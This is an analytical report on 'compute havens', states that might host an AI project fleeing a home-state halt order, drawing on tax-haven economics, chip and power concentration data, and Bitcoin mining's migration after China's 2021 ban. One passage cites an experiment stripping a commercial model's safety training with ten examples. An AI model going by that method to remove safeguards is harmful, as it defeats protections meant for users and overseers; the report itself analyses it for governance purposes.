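# Compute havens: which states might shelter an AI project fleeing regulation, and why

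## What a compute haven is and what a fleeing AI project would need

A compute haven is a state that lets an AI project continue work that its home government has restricted or halted. The term is modeled on "tax haven". The work is mainly training large AI models, in which a developer performs a vast number of arithmetic operations on data to produce a set of learned numbers, the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, wherever it was trained.

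The home state is the state whose rules the project is trying to escape. The host state is the one that receives the project's company, staff, model or computing work. A halt order is a government order to stop training, running or releasing an AI system. A frontier AI project is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest current capability.

As far as public records show, no frontier AI project has fled a halt order, so the evidence about which states would shelter one is indirect. It includes how other mobile businesses responded to crackdowns and the terms on which states obtain their chips.

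### Four kinds of move

An AI company can "leave" a country by registering elsewhere, relocating its staff, renting computers abroad or moving the training itself. These options differ greatly in cost and in how far they put the work beyond the home state's reach.

Registering a firm in another country changes which company law and tax office apply to it, but if its servers and engineers stay where they were, the old government can still send inspectors to the building. A government can also refuse to accept that a firm has changed nationality. China, for example, pulled back Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore.

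Emigrating staff take their know-how with them. This is very valuable because people turn the other ingredients into a model, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. But a team that arrives without weights or chips has to start again.

AI developers often rent computing power because large data centres cost so much to build, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The tenant can be on another continent. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026 came from data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. The host states are not compute havens in the sense used here, because the Chinese laboratories are avoiding American restrictions on chip exports, not an order from Beijing. If Beijing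 did order such a laboratory to stop, having its servers abroad would not protect managers who remained in China.

Relocating the training itself means putting the weights, code and data on chips in the host's territory, with operators there and all of it under the host's law. Only this move puts the work out of reach of the home state's officials, and it also requires most of what the other moves require.

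Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies should check on their largest AI customers, but warned that the scheme would fail unless many states adopted it, because AI work would migrate to places with laxer oversight. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the broader claim that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative drives activity towards offshore providers and illicit supply chains. His evidence, which concerns chip smugglers and office workers who use forbidden chatbots, shows that people get around restrictions, but not that a laboratory with thousands of staff and a data centre the size of a town would relocate.

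### What the host would have to supply

Sastry and colleagues list data, algorithms, computing power and people as the inputs to AI development. Data, algorithms and finished weights are files, which cost almost nothing to copy and which a government has great trouble keeping inside its borders. Computing power requires chips, which are physical objects that a seller can refuse to deliver, and a large installation of them is hard to hide because of the power it draws. A fleeing project could therefore easily take the files it needs to run an existing model somewhere else, but training the next model would depend on chips, the hardest input to move.

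The table sets out a fuller list of needs, divided by who can meet them.

| Need | What a host can grant alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their upkeep | A site, customs clearance | The chips, spare parts, the maker's software updates, export licences |
| Power | Permits, a grid connection, fuel if it has its own | Turbines and transformers, which most states import |
| Staff | Visas, residence, tax terms | Whether people will come, and the home state's hold over its citizens |
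| Money | Public funds, for a rich state | Banks and investors with business in the home state |
| Legal cover | A licence to operate, refusal to extradite or to enforce foreign orders | The firm's assets and customers elsewhere |
| Physical protection | Police, guards, a closed site | Air defence and intelligence, often from an ally |

Almost any government can issue visas and refuse to extradite. Fewer can fund an AI project, though several Gulf monarchies can, and far fewer can supply the chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and chips designed by the American company Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, reports that chip production is what limits new data centres and that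 adding factories takes years, and concludes that the shortage has given the United States leverage. A host that offended Washington would have to seek new suppliers while even buyers on good terms with the United States were waiting for chips.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the returns on data centres in different countries and found that the speed of connecting a site to power mattered more than electricity prices or tax incentives. It estimated that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. The United States and the United Arab Emirates ranked highest. A state that can quickly provide a connected site would therefore be more useful to a fleeing project, provided that the project can get chips there.

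### Where the computing power is

Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that about three-quarters of the total performance of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and about 15% in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, all strong in older kinds of supercomputing, had marginal shares.

The October 2026 update of *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch used customs and production records, whereas the 2025 count covered identified supercomputers, so the slightly lower American figure does not mean a decline. If anything, the concentration is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that reports Epoch's numbers second-hand, puts the American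 share of each year's new supply at 60 to 63% in 2022–24, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

Electrical capacity is similarly concentrated. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data centres worldwide in 2024, including 9.2 gigawatts (67%) in the United States. It projects that in 2030 the American share will be 73%, while China will have 2.5 gigawatts and Britain 1.4.

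The figures for China are the least reliable in all of these sources. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on computing clusters, treats them as lower bounds because so much of China's infrastructure goes unreported. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all the chips Chinese users can access, including those smuggled in or rented abroad. It estimated the total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, the standard unit of comparison, but gave that number as accurate only to within a factor of ten. By comparison, Stanford HAI's total for the world is 17.1 million.

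If the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 10%, all other countries share about 18%, which would be some three million H100-equivalents on Stanford HAI's total. But a fleeing project could not count on using all of that, because American companies own most of the world's chips, wherever the chips are located. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government could not expect the owner of an American data centre on its soil to rent it to a project under an American halt order. It could seize the data centre, but it would then get no more spare parts.

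More capacity is planned outside the two leaders. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates (5 gigawatts), India (5), South Korea (4), Canada (3.6), Saudi Arabia (3.5) and Brazil (2.5). According to the forecast, such projects are more likely to fall through than American or European ones.

### A training run in numbers

How much of this would a fleeing project need? Computing work comes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the time that a run takes is

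time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice).

A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would use fifty times the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and the project gets 40% of that, 100,000 chips would deliver 4×10^19 FLOP per second and finish the run in about 145 days. With 750 chips, the same run would take about 53 years.

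| Chips | Time for 5×10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 53 years | 13 months |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 29 days |
| 40,000 | 1 year | 7 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 3 days |

A cluster of 750 chips is close to the size at which the US chip rule of November 2026 begins to require a licence for data centres with Chinese tenants, which is about 760 H100s by ChinaTalk's reckoning. It would be a serious purchase for a small country, but far too small for frontier training. The main obstacle to training at the frontier is getting enough chips. Many national grids could supply the electricity, since 100,000 H100s with their cooling and networking need something like 140 megawatts. The host would also need repeated deliveries of chips. World AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so a host that bought 100,000 chips and then lost its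 supplier would fall behind the frontier quite fast. These requirements rule out most small states as hosts for frontier training. Regulators can take less comfort from the right-hand column, which shows that a cluster of 750 chips could reach the European threshold in little over a year.

Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. Suppose a model uses a trillion weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Each token then takes about 2×10^12 FLOP. Even at 10% of their rated speed, 750 chips can produce about 37,000 tokens a second, enough for around 900 simultaneous users at 40 tokens a second each. Stored at one byte per weight, the model fits in the memory of two eight-chip servers. Many states have that much hardware. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that found public cloud regions in 39 countries, 30 of which offered the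 graphics chips that AI uses.

Altering a finished model can cost even less. Gomes also describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of a commercial OpenAI model with ten examples, for under twenty cents. A state with a few hundred chips could therefore host a project that brought its weights and wanted to run or modify them, but it could not host the training of a successor.

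### Why the question became practical in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. It called the order a misunderstanding and said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reported that the government had used export controls, under the Commerce Department. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described this as an escalation in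 the use of such controls on frontier models.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Its secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Access returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

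The directive is the closest thing on record to a halt order against a frontier project, though it stopped the use of two models and did not restrict training. It limited access by nationality, not location, so moving to a server in another country would not have avoided it. The host country's own engineers are foreign nationals, and the order forbade giving them access. It also lasted only 18 days, far less time than it takes to build a data centre. Anthropic complied, objected in public and negotiated.

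A column in CounterPunch, an American political magazine, urged Anthropic and its rivals to re-register abroad, move their operations too, and seek out governments that would promise non-interference in return for "infrastructure investment and a reasonable tax rate". This is the basic bargain of a compute haven. The column did not name a country that would offer it or explain where the chips would come from. It is one writer's opinion, and there is no sign that any AI laboratory has acted on it.

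Local resistance to data centres is another source of pressure. Legislators in several US states have proposed moratoria on new ones. These would delay building without affecting existing training, but the Carnegie Endowment found delay to be the most expensive factor. On its figures, a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price of power to open a year sooner. Moratoria therefore give companies a reason to build in the Gulf, or simply in the next state. They do not appear to be driving construction abroad on a large scale yet, since the American share of new chips rose through the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's figures as relayed by Banyan Hill.

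An AI project flees when it moves abroad and the purpose or effect of the move is to continue something that its home state has forbidden. Building abroad with the home state's approval is different. A company that opens a data centre in Abu Dhabi with an American export licence for the chips has its home government's consent and remains subject to its orders, including any order to shut the site down. But if a project ever wanted to escape such an order, it would look to the data centres now being built with Washington's approval. Whether it could use them would depend on the owner of the chips as well as the host government.

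## Economic models of havens and what they predict about hosts

Tax havens are the best-studied example of states that shelter foreign business from another state's law. Economists have worked out why some states become havens, what they earn from it and what it would cost to make them stop. Much of this reasoning applies to a state deciding whether to take in an AI project.

### Which states become tax havens

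Roughly 15% of countries are tax havens, according to *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006). They are mostly small, commonly with under a million people, and richer than average. They also score well on measures of governance, including political stability, the rule of law and control of corruption. For a typical country of under a million people, the probability of being a haven rises from 24% to 63% as the quality of government improves from Brazil's level to Portugal's. In the paper's 2009 revision, the figures are 26% and 61%.

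Haven business might itself improve a country's government, so the two economists also used the origin of each country's legal system as a stand-in for the quality of its government. The effect of government quality was at least as strong with this measure. They argue that low taxes attract little investment to a badly governed country, so it gains little by offering them.

The usual explanation for why havens are small is that a small country cannot change the return investors get worldwide. If it taxes foreign capital, some of the capital leaves and local wages and land prices fall, so its own residents bear the tax. It does better to tax wages and land directly. The argument assumes that the location gives investors no special profits that the government could tax, and that their home country does not cancel the benefit by collecting the tax itself. The havens did prosper, growing 3.3%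 a year per head between 1982 and 1999 against 1.4% for the world, according to figures Dharmapala and Hines cite.

The finding on governance probably holds for AI. A laboratory would put its weights and billions of dollars of equipment under the host's courts and police, so it would prefer Singapore or Abu Dhabi to North Korea. The finding that havens tend to be small is less likely to hold, because frontier training needs so much power and so many chips. A state that can connect a large site to the grid quickly can also charge for doing so, as a mining country charges for its ore.

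The assumption about the home country matters even more. If a halt order also applies to a company's foreign subsidiaries and to the home country's citizens abroad, a permissive host offers them little relief. A host's permission would most help a project that had already cut its ties with the home country.

### Selling an exemption

Slemrod and Wilson (2009), in *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens*, treat havens as parasites on the revenue of other countries, which spend resources trying to limit the loss. In their model, the smaller countries choose to become havens.

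A compute haven would profit from another state's restriction in the same way. The stricter the restriction, the more an exemption from it is worth. But the home state can lift the restriction, as Washington did with its directive to Anthropic, and the host would suddenly lose its business. A state that has built a data centre for a fleeing project risks much more than a tax haven, which loses only some fees when its customers leave. It would therefore want payment in advance or a site that it could rent to someone else.

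In *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty*, Palan (2002) describes havens as states that put their sovereignty to commercial use. He traces the practice to attempts to reconcile separate national legal systems with an integrating world market, and gives little weight to the postwar rise in taxes and regulation. In his *History of tax havens*, he adds that the strategy developed gradually, often for reasons that had little to do with its eventual use. A compute haven could similarly start with a data centre built for ordinary customers.

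Most of the seventy or so havens in the counts Palan cites were only booking centres, which recorded transactions for business that stayed in London, New York and Tokyo. An AI company could move its registered address to such a haven, but it would still need somewhere to train its models. *Tax competition and the race to the bottom*, by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, extends the idea to "data havens", which use weak privacy law and promises of no oversight to attract technology companies. A government can also provide these through legislation alone.

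### Why the last haven costs most to close

*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models a high-tax country that pays two havens to give up the haven business. Part of the country's capital never leaves. A share h₁ would go only to the first haven and a share h₂ only to the second, because of language or distance, for example. The remaining share, m, goes to whichever haven charges less. Neither haven can charge more than the home tax rate t, because investors would then keep their capital at home and pay the tax.

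While both havens are open, they undercut each other to win m. No pair of fixed fees is stable, so the model gives average incomes. If h₁ is the larger loyal share, these are

first haven: h₁ × t

second haven: h₁ × t × (h₂ + m) ÷ (h₁ + m)

When one haven closes, the other can charge all its customers the full rate t. Its income rises to (h + m) × t, where h is its own loyal share.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the tax on all the country's capital would come to $10 billion, and that h₁ is 10%, h₂ is 5% and m is 25%. The havens then earn $1 billion and about $0.86 billion while they compete. The country can close both for about $1.86 billion by making a joint offer, payable only if both accept. If it buys out the larger haven first, it pays $1 billion, but the smaller one becomes a monopolist earning $3 billion and will not close for less, which brings the total to $4 billion. Starting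 with the smaller haven costs even more, about $4.36 billion.

Elsayyad and Konrad show that closing havens one at a time always costs a country more than it is worth, if the country values tax revenue highly enough to keep its tax rate up. Closing only one of two havens leaves the country worse off than closing neither, because the remaining haven raises its fees. If the country cannot make the havens a joint offer, it is cheapest to start with the strongest one. Slemrod and Wilson had found that even partial elimination helps non-haven countries. Elsayyad and Konrad attribute the disagreement to competition between havens, which the earlier model does not specifically include.

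In practice, governments dealt with havens one by one. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began its campaign against havens in 1998. By 2004, according to Dharmapala and Hines, 33 jurisdictions had promised to share tax information and five still refused. A later minimum tax on multinational companies was closer to a joint approach. More than 140 countries and territories endorsed it in 2021, according to the *Global Tax Evasion Report*.

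How well the result applies to AI depends on whether a project wants to run a finished model or train a frontier one. Dozens of countries have enough chips to run a finished model, so if a coalition closed these hosts one at a time, the remaining ones could charge more and more. Few states could host frontier training, so the first willing host might already be close to a monopolist. On this reasoning, a coalition that could not sign up every state at once should begin with the most capable hosts, such as the Gulf monarchies, even if smaller states would be easier to persuade.

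Governments may be unable to reach a worldwide agreement. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects efforts to set common AI rules within clubs of countries with similar interests, while differing interests and high stakes push governments towards isolation. A club that barred fleeing projects only from its own members would send their business to states outside the club.

### The host's decision rule

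Elsayyad and Konrad modelled payments because they are simpler to analyse than threats. A state that receives an AI project would have to consider both, and a simple rule for its choice is to accept if

R + K − D > q × S

R is the income the host expects from the project, including rent, taxes and investment. K is the project's strategic value to the host, such as access to the model and skilled staff. D is the harm the host expects from the AI itself, for example through an accident or misuse. Other states punish the host with probability q, and the punishment would cost it S. R, K, D and S are sums of money over the same period.

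Suppose, using invented figures, R + K is $4 billion, D is $0.5 billion and S is $20 billion. The host gains $3.5 billion before any punishment, so it accepts only if q is below 3.5 ÷ 20, or 17.5%. If S is only $1 billion, it accepts whatever q is, since even certain punishment costs less than it gains. The table adds two more invented cases.

| Host | R + K | D | S | Accepts if q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
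| Rich state that relies on American chips and protection | $4bn | $0.5bn | $20bn | below 17.5% |
| State already under heavy sanctions | $4bn | $0.5bn | $1bn | anything |
| The same rich state as the last willing host | $8bn | $0.5bn | $20bn | below 37.5% |
| Sanctioned state that fears the AI | $4bn | $4.5bn | $1bn | never |

The first two rows and the evidence on governance together suggest that the states most willing to accept a project are not the ones the project would choose. A sanctioned state has little left to lose, but it also has few chips and offers poor protection for property. A rich, orderly state would be a better host but has more to lose by accepting the project.

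The third row shows the last-haven effect. As other hosts drop out, the income available to those remaining rises, so a threat that deterred the first host may fail to deter the last. To keep the last one out, the coalition has to make punishment harsher or more certain.

Punishment is hard to make certain because it also hurts the state that imposes it. Export limits on China cost Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in a single quarter (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). A prospective host might reasonably guess that a supplier would hesitate to lose another large customer, and lower its estimate of q. Punishing one host would raise other prospective hosts' estimates.

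In the last row, the host refuses even if nobody threatens it. A more capable AI may raise both K and D, so officials' beliefs about its dangers could determine whether the host accepts the project.

### Where the comparison with tax havens fails

A tax haven needs a company registry, lawyers and a few statutes. Dainoff's *Outlaw Heaven* describes banking secrecy as a "virtual resource" that states without natural resources or a large population can create by writing laws. A compute haven needs an AI data centre, which laws alone cannot create. Data centres are hard to hide and depend on imported chips, so a compute haven is easier to find and punish than a tax haven.

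Tax losses are also divisible. If a country recovers half the revenue it was losing to havens, it has solved half the problem and can tolerate the rest. A halt on frontier AI may be different, because if its purpose is to prevent anyone from building a particular kind of system, one sheltered project may be enough to defeat it. The home state would then have reason to pay or threaten far more than any tax authority would, and the last host could ask for more in return.

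These two differences have opposite effects, and chip supply probably determines which is stronger. While a host depends on imported chips, its suppliers can slow a sheltered project even if they cannot make the host expel it. They would have much less influence over a host that already had enough chips for the training run or could make its own.

Elsayyad and Konrad's model also differs from the AI case because it assumes that investors can fully rely on a haven's promise of secrecy. An AI project would have to trust its host to leave its weights and machines alone for years, after it could no longer return home.

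### Whether regulation drives AI companies abroad

AI companies often warn governments that strict rules will send development elsewhere. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects examples. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage", moving to wherever the rules are lightest, would shift development to places with minimal oversight. It told the British government that companies choose where to train models partly by regulatory clarity and ease of compliance, and that investment and talent would follow. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad.

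The argument is that compliance costs money, approval takes time in a fast-moving field, and talent and capital go where the rules are lighter. All three claims are plausible, but there is little evidence of actual departures. The companies making the warnings stand to gain from lighter rules. The founders were considering moving their headquarters, which they could do without moving any computing.

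Abiri replies that the supposed refuges have rules too. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and a mandatory security review delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets. On that view, access to investors and workers matters much more than regulation when a firm chooses a country.

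Other parts of the reply are weaker. In Britain, financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more funding, but that scheme is meant to help firms bring products to market, which a halt order prevents. A survey that Abiri offers as early evidence on AI regulation asked investors about digital assets. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can be very expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

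A simpler objection to the industry argument is that AI companies already pay high salaries and rents in the San Francisco area to be near staff, investors and customers. To escape American law altogether, a company would have to stop doing business in the United States, and few would give up that market to avoid a safety test.

AI activity could still shift abroad without any company moving. If rules slowed American laboratories, foreign rivals would gain ground, and American cloud companies might offer their customers Chinese models instead. This is a real drawback of the United States regulating alone, but it could happen without a compute haven.

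A company's choice can be written in much the same form as the host's. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a firm complies with a rule if

k < ρ × (F + L)

where k is the yearly cost of complying, F the fine, L the damage to its reputation and ρ the chance that it commits a breach and the regulator catches and punishes it. In the book's illustration, complying costs 100 million rupees, the fine is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss is 1 billion and ρ is 15%. Defying the rule has an expected cost of 525 million rupees, so the firm complies, and it would do so at any ρ above about 3%.

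Firms can also look for ways around a rule without relocating. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated companies that learn where a legal limit lies and copy one another's profitable tricks near it. Regulation that adapted to their behaviour reduced harm to consumers only from 0.202 to 0.194 on the model's scale. These simulated results are weak evidence about any real industry, but an AI laboratory facing a limit on training runs would have an obvious reason to stay just under it before considering a move abroad.

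Leaving is a third option, with a cost M that includes the move itself, lost customers and staff, and whatever the home state can still seize. It makes sense only if M is lower than both the cost of complying and the expected cost of defiance over the same period. Nobody seems to have estimated M for an AI company. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) and *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) model the dealings between AI developers, users and regulators, but both list relocation as something they leave out.

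For ordinary regulation, k is small compared with M, so critics of the industry argument are probably right that few companies would leave over testing or reporting rules. Under a lasting halt order, k would be the value of all the work the order forbids, which for a frontier laboratory could be most of the company's value. Complying might then cost more than leaving, but the laboratory would still need to find a host with chips, and enough of its staff would have to be willing to move there.

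## Statistics on activity that moved after a crackdown

No AI project is known to have fled a halt order, so the closest figures cover where bank deposits, Bitcoin miners and data centres went after governments changed the rules on them. These figures also show how the receiving states behaved.

### Bank deposits after the 2009 tax treaties

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. Every haven agreed within five days, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested whether depositors then moved their money back to their home countries.

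They used quarterly figures on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositor's country, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. Their basic equation, for each pair of a country and a haven, was

log(deposits) = constant + β × treaty + pair effect + quarter effect + error

where "treaty" is 1 once the pair can exchange information and 0 before. The pair effect absorbs lasting features such as distance or a common language, and the quarter effect absorbs shocks common to all, such as the financial crisis. What remains in β is the change that goes with a treaty.

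A treaty between, say, France and Switzerland cut French deposits in Swiss banks by about 11%. Tax evaders own perhaps half of such deposits, so their own deposits would have fallen by nearer 22%, and most of their money stayed where it was. Deposits did not change in the quarter of signing, but they were about 12% lower after two quarters and 16% lower after three.

Very little of the money in tax havens returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, and each new treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits in havens it had no treaty with by about 1.2%. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. The treaties also did not make Europeans with Swiss accounts declare more of their interest.

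The havens did little more than the threat required. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which brought them closer to the required 12 without helping any country that was losing tax. The treaties were also weak, because a tax office could ask only about a named person it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests in five years under more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. A coalition that asked possible compute havens for a set number of agreements, or for inspections on request, might well get similarly minimal compliance.

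The evidence that deposits fell is stronger than the evidence that they moved to other havens. When Johannesen and Zucman controlled for all year-to-year changes in each depositor's country and each haven, they still found a modest fall but could no longer detect the shift to other havens. Their data also leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Switzerland.

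Johannesen and Zucman suggested that the G20 press havens to sign treaties with every country. They also discussed automatic exchange, in which banks report every foreign customer's income without being asked, but their data end too early to measure its effect. They argued that a complete network of such treaties could make evasion impossible. A tax withheld in every haven could do the same, they argued, and they left open which was better. Europe already had a partial version of such a tax. From 2005, many havens automatically taxed the interest Europeans earned there and passed most of the proceeds to the home country. When the treaties came, deposits moved only to havens outside that scheme, so even automatic rules did not stop deposits from moving while some havens stayed out. For AI, the nearest equivalent of automatic exchange would be requiring cloud companies everywhere to report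 every customer that does very large training runs.

### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

China's June 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the measured case closest to a halt order on AI, because the government stopped a computing business and some of its hardware left the country. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. The combined speed of their computers is the network's hashrate, measured in exahashes (10^18 attempts) per second.

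The best record of where Bitcoin is mined is a map kept by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It uses data from mining pools, which combine many miners' work and share out the reward, on where their members' internet addresses appear to be. The pools that take part cover only 32–38% of the world's hashrate (the computing power used for mining), according to the centre's *Methodology*, and a miner can fake a location by connecting through a server elsewhere.

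| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that China's share of bitcoin mining had been falling well before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019. The world's bitcoin hashrate dropped by 38% in June 2021. It regained part of the loss in July and August, which Rauchs took as a sign that some Chinese machines were already running abroad (*Geographic shift*, 2021). By late December it was almost back to its level before the drop.

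The shares in the table exaggerate the migration. If China's 46% had vanished and nobody had moved a machine, the American share would still have risen to about 31% and Kazakhstan's to about 15%. Absolute hashrate is a better guide, and in the United States it rose from 26.2 exahashes per second in June to 42.7 in August and 71 in January, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Some of those machines were surely new, but an increase of 63% in two months shows how quickly a host with spare power and space can take in computing hardware.

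Mining in China probably never stopped, even when its reported hashrate fell to zero after the ban. In September 2021 the reported figure rose from zero to 30.5 exahashes per second, or 22% of the world total, and nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks that many miners had kept working in secret, at first making their machines appear to be abroad and later growing confident enough to use Chinese servers. The centre's map also showed sizeable shares for Ireland and Germany, where it knew of no significant mining. The data were therefore least reliable just after the ban, when a government would most have wanted to know where the machines were.

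Russia had plenty of energy and a border with China, yet its hashrate fell by a third between August and January. The centre suggests that miners were wary of political risk, since the Russian central bank wanted to ban mining. This fits the finding that successful tax havens are well governed. The United States gained the most, but an AI project under an American halt order could not move there.

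### How Kazakhstan treated the miners

On 25 June 2021, within weeks of China's ban, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed a law legalising cryptocurrency mining. The law also set a charge of one tenge per kilowatt-hour from January 2022, according to VATupdate (2021). At that rate, a farm drawing one megawatt all year would owe about 8.8 million tenge.

Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity. Demand had been growing by 1–2% a year, but in 2021 it rose by 8%, or 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts, and the energy minister blamed the miners. Almaty, the largest city, had a total blackout in mid-July. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* (2021) reported that the grid operator was cutting off some miners by September. According to the journalist Kumenov, the minister proposed at the end of that month to limit the whole industry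 to 100 megawatts, at most a tenth of the increase he blamed on it.

In November the minister promised that law-abiding miners would keep their power as long as they did not endanger the country's energy security, the news site Forkast reported. But on 24 January 2022 the authorities cut off the miners' power for the rest of the month, according to CryptoSlate's *Kazakhstan is cutting off power supplies to crypto miners*. The next day a blackout hit southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan for about twelve hours (Estecahandy, 2023, *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*).

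Failures at three power plants also contributed to the shortage, cutting supply by more than 1,000 megawatts in the autumn, Forkast reported. Miners had added about the same amount to demand. But miners were easier to act against than ageing power stations, and they paid the state very little. In November Tokayev complained that Kazakhstan was second in the world for Bitcoin mining and "we practically do not see financial returns". His government estimated that unregistered farms might be using twice as much electricity as registered ones, according to Fortune (2021).

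From 2023, Kazakhstan charged crypto miners 1 to 25 tenge per kilowatt-hour, depending on what they paid for power, according to PwC (2022). Miners with the cheapest power owed the highest rates. ForkLog's *Kazakhstan’s president signs law setting mining tax rates* lists a charge of 10 tenge for miners who bought power at 5 to 10 tenge, which at least doubled their electricity costs. Miners who used renewable energy owed only 1 tenge.

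In 2026 Kazakhstan began trying to attract large miners again, on stricter terms. Approved companies can buy electricity directly from power stations under contracts of up to ten years, and in return they give 10% of the coins left after power costs to a national reserve, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan approves rules for strategic digital miners, ministry says*. The prime minister has since said that controlling energy use and collecting tax matter more than adding capacity, as Qazinform's *Kazakhstan explores new energy sources for cryptocurrency mining* reports.

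Foreign pressure played no visible part in this. Under the host's decision rule, Kazakhstan changed its policy because the income (R) was disappointing and the harm at home (D) was larger than expected, although the harm was a power shortage, not an AI accident. An AI project could cause a shortage too. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need about 140 megawatts, perhaps an eighth of the demand the miners added, but a gigawatt site of the kind planned in several countries would need nearly the full amount. A project would be safer with its own power station, or in a state with electricity to spare. It could not rely much on official assurances, since the minister's promise to lawful miners lasted less than three months.

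### Data centres after stricter data laws

Many countries restrict the sending of personal data abroad. If strict rules drive computing away, these laws might push data centres into neighbouring countries. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, looked for this effect in 195 countries between 2010 and 2024. They counted new data centres in a commercial property database, used a language model to grade each country's law, and checked a large sample of the grades by hand. They then compared countries that had adopted rules at least as strict as the European Union's with countries that had not yet done so or never did.

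On average, a country that tightened its law gained 0.83 extra data centres a year, but the standard error is 1.25, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 3.3. The result is clearer for countries with above-median GDP, which gained about 1.2 a year, or 40%. Smaller economies showed no measurable change.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta also added up the openings in the other countries of each region and found no shift when one country tightened its law, so lax neighbours do not seem to have gained business. The test could not detect a move to a distant hub, such as from Europe to the United States.

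Their explanation is that such a law works like a quota, forcing firms to do some of their computing at home. Suppose, with invented figures, that a unit of computing costs 1.00 abroad and 1.20 at home, and that a new law requires a firm to do half its computing at home. The average price rises to 1.10. If demand is inversely proportional to the square of the price, as in one setting of their model, the firm uses 17% less computing in total. But its domestic use rises from zero to 41% of the old total, so the country gets more data centres even though the law has made computing more expensive.

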